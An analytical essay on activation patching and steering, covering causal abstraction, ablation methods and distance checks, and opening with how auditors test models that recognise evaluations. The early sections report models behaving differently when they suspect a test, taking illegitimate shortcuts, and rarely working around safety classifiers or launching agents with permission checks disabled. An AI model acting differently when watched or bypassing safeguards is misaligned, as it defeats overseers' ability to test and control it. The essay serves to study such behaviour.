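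Anthropic has reported several results of this kind. Mishra and colleagues relay its finding that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests but misbehaved 8 per cent of the time in one trial under a particular steering vector. The system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. But deception rose more in Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models, according to a review of that model's card quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*.

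The newer figures measure how often models recognise tests, not how much this changes their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape a substantive choice. The share was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect.

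It isn't obvious which way recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes an analysis that translates activations into text instead of steering them. In some transcripts the model apparently recognised a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In others it apparently recognised that someone was testing whether it would refuse a request, and complied anyway.

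Steering has a different role here than in the cancellation example, where the researcher could observe the effect of one route without the other only in an unreachable state. The states of a model in real, unobserved use are all reachable, since real inputs produce them. The auditors don't have suitable inputs, so they use a steered state as a substitute, although almost surely no prompt produces it. Even if the model would misbehave in the steered state, the auditors need several further assumptions to draw a conclusion about real use.

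The steering must remove the model's recognition that it is being tested, not just its remarks about it. thezvi reports that in Opus 4.6 steering reduced those remarks but may have had little effect on unspoken awareness. If so, the model may still have recognised the test, and its good behaviour under steering is weak reassurance.

Auditors also need to know that any change in behaviour comes from the lost recognition, because steering could instead make a model less careful in general or work through a hidden pathway. They can compare the result with the effect of equally large vectors in unrelated directions. This helps to rule out general disruption, but not a pathway that responds specifically to the vector they are testing.

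Finally, the activations that auditors suppress must not do another job that the model needs in real use. Anthropic raises the possibility in the Opus 4.6 card that recognising a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, including real ones. Suppose that a request to help with a crime seems contrived, and that the same internal signal makes the model suspect a test and refuse. With the signal suppressed, the model complies. But a real criminal's request would set off the signal, and the model would refuse. The steered result would then correctly show what the signal does but wrongly predict how the model behaves in real use. thezvi remarks that this hypothesis shouldn't be very hard to test. One way would be to check whether the signal also rises on known misuse attempts from real users.

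The inference would be more convincing if it worked on models whose behaviour outside tests was already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in evaluations, which allows this check. If steering during an evaluation made these models act as they do elsewhere, that would support the method, at least for deliberately trained differences.

Auditors can also compare a model's behaviour under different prompts, which keeps every state reachable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This is tentative evidence, from a single task, that telling the newer model about a test can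 greatly change what it does. But it may have suspected a test even without the added line, so 34 per cent isn't necessarily its rate when unobserved. The line may also have worked as a hint to follow the rules.

Records of real use avoid the substitution. In its internal monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with those checks disabled. Together these made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. The 8 per cent for Claude 4.5 came from another model in scenarios built to provoke misbehaviour, so the two figures aren't comparable. Monitoring can also miss what a model conceals. But if steering suggested that a model would often bypass permission checks when unobserved, records like these would be the place to look for it.

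## Proposals to keep patches close to natural states

Woodward's condition lets a researcher set an activation to almost any value the program can store. Several proposals restrict these values so that researchers can learn more about ordinary operation from patches. Requiring the whole patched state to be reachable would not be useful, because researchers could then learn just as much about the next token by running an input that produces that state. The proposals therefore require something weaker, such as that each part has a natural value or that the whole state is close to natural states.

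### Which interventions an explanation must survive

In the theory of causal abstraction, an explanation of a network is a simpler causal model with fewer variables. Geiger and colleagues adapt a definition of correctness from Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019). It uses two translations. The first, τ, turns states of the network into states of the simple model, and the second, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. The explanation is correct if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

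τ(state of the network after I) = state of the simple model after ω(I)

So we must get the same result whether we intervene or translate first. An intervention that ω doesn't cover can't count against the explanation, so whether the explanation passes depends on which interventions the researcher allows.

Consider the toy network again, in which h1 and h2 both copy x and

y = h1 + 10 × ReLU(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

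The three rival explanations are that x reaches y through h1, through h2, or through the two together. If an explanation is correct, y will match whatever value of x the part it names carries. With two inputs, there are four interchange interventions on each part, but two of them copy a run's activations back into the same run and change nothing.

| Allowed interventions | Through h1 | Through h2 | Through both together |
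|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the input | 2 of 2 correct | 2 of 2 correct | 2 of 2 correct |
| Interchanges on the named part | 3 of 4 correct | 2 of 4 correct | 4 of 4 correct |

If we allow only changes to the input, all three explanations pass, including the one about h2, which is wrong even about ordinary operation. It fails under interchanges, which also count against the explanation about h1, because copying h1 = 1 into the run on x = 0 gives 6. The third explanation gets a perfect score, but only because copying both activations is the same as running the network on the other input. If we also allow h1 = 1 with h2 = 0, it fails too, since the output is 6, which neither value of x produces.

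Using a wider set of interventions therefore makes a test stricter, but not always better. The third explanation is true of everything the network does on real inputs, and it fails only when the interventions include a state that no input produces.

The set of allowed interventions also limits what an explanation can describe. Geiger and colleagues represent an ablation study with a simple model that has three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the researcher has ablated the component. Such a study can show that the network uses a concept, but not how, because the simple model has no variable for the concept's values.

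### Natural parts in unnatural wholes

For tests that use interchanges, Geiger and colleagues translate a part's value into the explanation's terms only if some input produces that value. This rules out a patch that sets a ReLU unit's output to −2, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The rule ensures that some input can produce each patched value, but not that a single input can produce them all together.

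In one special case, the combination is reachable as well. Geiger and colleagues built a small network that takes four shapes as input and outputs "true" if the first two and the last two both match or both differ. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. The explanation they tested has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. Replacing both at once, from two different source inputs, allows 81³ = 531,441 combinations of inputs, and the explanation passes on all of them. In the patched layer, four neurons receive only the first pair and another four receive only the second. A layer that takes one half from each of two runs is therefore the same layer the network would produce if given the first pair from one run and the second pair from the other.

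Transformers rarely separate their inputs so neatly, which is why the Louvre patch creates a jointly unreachable state.

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, replaces activations with real values from other inputs, but only where the explanation being tested implies that the output should stay the same. In an Alignment Forum post comparing it with two other methods, Erik describes it as a test of what an explanation implies is irrelevant. If the explanation is that x affects y only through h1, for example, we can replace h2 with its value from a randomly chosen input. In the toy network, this raises the average output over both inputs from 0.5 to 1.75, so the explanation fails.

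Before replacing activations, causal scrubbing splits the network into separate paths. Suppose component A feeds B and C, and B also feeds C. The method makes one copy of A for the path through B and another for the direct path to C, and each copy can take its value from a different input. Each value occurs on a real input, but no single input gives A two values at once. Overwriting A's one stored value can't do this either, so a researcher has to patch the connections separately.

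Erik's third method, locally consistent abstraction, checks only the immediate effects of each step. An explanation that meets the full definition of causal abstraction also passes this check and the usual interchange test. Erik thinks these are the only cases where passing one test guarantees passing another, though he hasn't worked out every counterexample. Causal scrubbing and the usual interchange test compare only final outputs, so if a network always outputs the same number, an explanation can include any number of made-up intermediate steps and still pass both.

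### Changing the causes as well

Another approach avoids unnatural combinations by changing an activation's causes along with it. Suppose a barometer's needle had been lower. On Woodward's reading, something moved the needle without changing the weather. On a backtracking reading, the needle would have been lower because the air pressure was lower, so we would expect a storm.

Lewis and Woodward both exclude backtracking from their accounts of causation, but it has other uses. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalizes it using counterfactual worlds that keep all the actual causal laws but have different background conditions. This suits diagnosis, where we want to know what earlier difference would explain a different result. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) likewise leaves every equation unchanged and chooses new background values that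 depend on the actual ones.

*Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing earlier events when needed to keep a counterfactual scenario realistic. In its example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. If we ask what would have happened had Tom not fallen, an ordinary intervention keeps the sudden braking and holds Tom upright. The proposed method looks for a more realistic scenario, such as one in which the bus slows down gradually.

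To set a variable A to a new value, the method searches for values of A and its causes that

- give A the required value,
- are each natural enough, given the values of their own causes, and
- otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual values.

In the experiments, a value is "natural enough" if it isn't in the extreme tails of its distribution. With the threshold at 0.0001, it must lie between the 0.01th and 99.99th percentiles. If changing A alone meets this standard, the method makes an ordinary intervention.

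One experiment has three variables, where n1 affects n2 and both affect n3. The researchers trained a model on data from this system and used it to predict n3 if n2 changed from 0.71 to 0.19. The prediction was off by 2.31 when they left n1 alone, but by 0.03 when they also adjusted n1 to keep the pair realistic. Over the whole test set, this adjustment reduced the average error for changes to n2 from 0.297 to 0.114.

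Part of this improvement may come from leaving out difficult cases, because Hao and colleagues report errors only where a natural solution exists. The error in n3 also fell slightly for changes to n1, from 0.382 to 0.354, even though n1 has no causes to adjust. In a separate experiment on images of handwritten digits, the method found no solution for 794 of 10,000 cases at the loosest threshold and 1,166 at the strictest.

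The errors arose because a trained model had to predict the consequences of unfamiliar combinations. Patching a neural network requires no such prediction, because the network itself computes the result. The gain in accuracy is therefore no reason to use backtracking for patches, though backtracking may still give results that are more relevant to ordinary operation.

This restriction severely limits our ability to test claims about a single component. Suppose we ask what the toy network would do on x = 0 if h1 were 1. The only natural way to make h1 equal 1 is to change x to 1, which also makes h2 and y equal 1. This is just the ordinary run on x = 1, so it can't show which component matters. Hao and colleagues accept that ordinary interventions "have clear advantages in revealing causal relations" when researchers infer their effects correctly.

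In a transformer, searching for the natural causes of a state would mean searching for a prompt that produces it. By Mishra and colleagues' theorems, almost no steered state has a prompt that produces it exactly, so a researcher would have to accept one that comes close. This is a good way to find out what sort of input would put the model in a given state, but it shows little about what any one part of the state does.

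### What to put in place of an activation

Zero and mean ablation led to different conclusions about whether h2 matters in the toy network. Researchers can also replace an activation with its value from another input (resampling) or add random noise to it. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that reduces the model's average performance least. The table compares all five methods on h2 when x is 1 and the normal output is 1.

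| Method | New value of h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 |
| Resampling | 0 or 1 | 6 or 1 |
| Noise n | 1 + n | 1, or more if n is below −0.5 |
| Optimal | Any constant of at least 0.5 | 1 |

Setting h2 to zero or resampling it can activate the hidden pathway, even though h2 does take those values. Replacing h2 with its mean does not change the output, although h2 never takes that value. Whether a replacement value is natural for one component is therefore a poor guide to whether the patch will mislead.

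Optimal ablation gives the right answer here, since the network can do without the information in h2. But an optimal constant need not be close to any natural value, and in this network 100 works as well as 0.5.

In causal tracing, the researcher instead adds random noise to the input's embedding, then restores one activation to its original value to see whether the right answer returns. In the toy network, adding noise n to x = 1 makes both activations 1 + n. Restoring h1 to 1 leaves h2 at 1 + n, which activates the hidden pathway if n is below −0.5. If the noise is normally distributed with mean 0, this happens in about 0.6 per cent of runs when the standard deviation is 0.2 and about 31 per cent when it is 1.

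Real models can be sensitive to the amount of noise too. Heimersheim and Nanda report that a model can still complete the prompt correctly with slightly less noise than the original causal tracing experiments used, in which case the researcher has no lost answer to restore.

One proposal is to copy activations between two similar prompts, partly because this tends to keep the model closer to its ordinary states. However, the method finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Copying activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal which parts distinguish the two politicians, but not a part that detects that the answer should be a country.

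The direction of copying also matters. Suppose C is on only when A and B are both on, and both are on for a clean prompt and off for a corrupted one. If we copy B from the corrupted run into the clean run, C turns off, so B seems important. If we copy A from the clean run into the corrupted run, C stays off, so A seems unimportant. Both patched runs have A on and B off, but we reach different conclusions because we compare them with different original runs. No rule about natural states could prevent that. If C instead needs only one of A and B, copying B from the corrupted run leaves C on, while copying A from the clean run turns C on, so copying from clean to corrupted is the better way to find both.

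The rest of the network sometimes compensates for an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over when the usual ones are ablated, and cite a study in which the backup heads restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 10 to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only 3. A more natural replacement value wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the backup heads may respond to the missing information rather than to an unnatural patch.

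A researcher can avoid unnatural states by not patching. *reward-lens* offers a way to do this for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. It calculates how much each layer contributes directly to the final score in an ordinary run. In tests on two reward models, these contributions predicted the effects of patching poorly, with average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03. The tests used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities.

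For helpfulness in the first model, the last MLP layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.60, but patching the first MLP layer had the largest effect, 30.31. The results differ because the first layer affects the score mainly through later layers, and direct contributions leave out those indirect effects. Direct contributions therefore can't replace patching for most causal questions.

### Training a patch to land near natural states

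The usual training objective of distributed alignment search (DAS) rewards only the right output, regardless of how the model produces it. Grant and colleagues add a second objective, the counterfactual latent loss, which favors patched states that resemble natural ones.

For each patch, the researcher works out which values the high-level variables should have afterwards. If the patch should produce a subject that is plural and a verb in the past tense, for instance, the researcher collects natural activations from inputs with those properties and averages them. The average, h_CL, becomes the target for the patched activation ĥ:

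L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises the patch's distance from the target, and the second rewards a patch that points in the same direction as the target. Suppose the target is (3, 4) and the patch gives (3, 0). The squared distance is 16 and the cosine is 0.6. Each is halved, so the loss is 8 − 0.3 = 7.7. If the patch reaches the target exactly, the loss is −0.5, its lowest possible value. Training minimises the usual DAS loss plus a weighted L_CL term.

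Adding the new loss with a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model without reducing accuracy. The more precise figures come from an artificial task, in which Grant and colleagues generated activations in ten clusters, one for each class, and trained a small network to tell the classes apart. They then trained DAS using either the output alone or a version of the new loss alone that applies only to the directions carrying the relevant variables.

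| Training objective | Earth mover's distance | Accuracy of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

Both kinds of patch produced the right class almost every time, but the second kind stayed much closer to the natural distribution. When the researchers found directions using one group of classes and tested them on another, directions from the new loss worked better. Across 30 results, accuracy on the test classes tended to be lower when activations during training were further from natural ones, and this distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

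This is good evidence that distance can predict poor transfer in that task, but it doesn't establish that distance causes the poor transfer. The new loss also gives DAS more information, since it specifies a target activation as well as an output.

The method averages natural examples of the target state, so it needs such examples to exist. If two variables always vary together, no natural example separates them, and researchers can't use the method in the experiments where patching has the greatest advantage over ordinary runs.

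An average of natural states can also be a bad target. In Grant and colleagues' ReLU circuit, the average of the two natural states for class A scores zero, so the new loss would pull patches for class A towards a state that the circuit assigns to class B. The same problem undermined their convex hull check. It didn't arise in the artificial task because each class there formed a single cluster around its average.

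Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a patch closer to natural states can still activate hidden pathways, and that the loss also removes harmless differences. They recommend that researchers report how far their patches are from natural states and repeat the patches in different contexts. They also suggest checking which ReLU units a patch turns on or off. This would have exposed the hidden unit in their circuit.

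### Measuring how far a patch has gone

A simpler proposal leaves the patch alone and flags it if the result looks unusual. *reward-lens* does this with the Mahalanobis distance. For an activation a, and natural activations with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance is

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

With one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations between a and the mean. With more dimensions, D also accounts for how the coordinates vary together. If two coordinates usually rise and fall together, a state where one is high and the other low gets a larger distance than a state where both are high.

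By default, *reward-lens* flags a patch when D is above 2. This is a sensible cutoff in one dimension, where about 95 per cent of values from a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean. But D tends to grow with the number of dimensions. If natural activations have a multivariate normal distribution in d dimensions, the average of D² is d.

| Dimensions | Square root of the average D² | Natural activations with D above 2 |
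|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 94.7% |
| 4,096 | 64 | practically all |

One of the paper's two reward models has 4,096-dimensional activations. The paper mentions no adjustment for this, and as described, the check would flag nearly every unedited activation. The paper also gives no results from the check, so it provides no evidence that the cutoff separates good patches from bad ones.

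Estimating Σ is difficult too. The formula uses the inverse of Σ, but the estimate has no inverse unless the researcher has more sample activations than dimensions or corrects the estimate.

A researcher could fix the cutoff by setting it using natural activations, for example at a distance that only 1 per cent of them exceed, which is about 65.6 in 4,096 dimensions. But the check then misses large edits in a single direction. Shifting each activation by 10 standard deviations along one direction adds 100 to D² on average, which is small compared with its usual value of 4,096. Only about 11 per cent of the shifted activations would exceed the cutoff. Measuring the distance along the edited direction as well would work better.

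Mean ablation sets the activation to μ, where D is zero, so the patch passes any check that only sets an upper limit on D. But with 4,096 dimensions, natural activations typically have a D of about 64, and almost none are close to μ. A lower limit on D would catch these patches.

Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways showed that even a well-designed distance check can't identify the mechanism behind an effect. Such checks are therefore more useful for deciding which patches to examine further than for certifying that a patch is safe.

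### Steering along the natural distribution

A steering vector moves every activation in the same direction, but natural activations may lie along a curve. Suppose a model represents the hours on a clock as twelve points around a circle of radius 1, with 12 o'clock at (0, 1), 3 o'clock at (1, 0) and 6 o'clock at (0, −1). The vector from 12 to 6 is (0, −2). Adding it to the state for 12 gives the state for 6, but adding half of it gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every hour. Adding the full vector to the state for 3 gives (1, −2), which is more than twice as far from the centre as any natural state.

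To steer along the natural distribution, we would instead move the state around the circle. Halfway from 12 to 6, it would represent 3 or 9, depending on the direction. The full rotation from 12 to 6 would also turn 3 into 9. We would first have to estimate the shape of the natural distribution from a sample of activations.

Another option is to make the edit first and then move the result to the nearest natural state. Grant and colleagues note that some existing methods do this, though it can partly undo the edit. In the toy network, both natural states lie on the line where h1 equals h2. If we set h1 to 1 while x is 0, the nearest point on that line is (0.5, 0.5), which gives y = 0.5. The correction avoids the hidden pathway, but it halves the change to h1 and changes h2, so we can no longer tell which change affected the output.

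That loss matters less to someone who wants to change a model's behaviour than to someone who wants to explain one component. For example, an auditor who steers a model away from recognising a test may not mind which activations change. But auditors often look for rare behaviour, and the activations that produce it may be missing from the sample. A method that keeps the model close to its usual activations could then steer it away from that behaviour.
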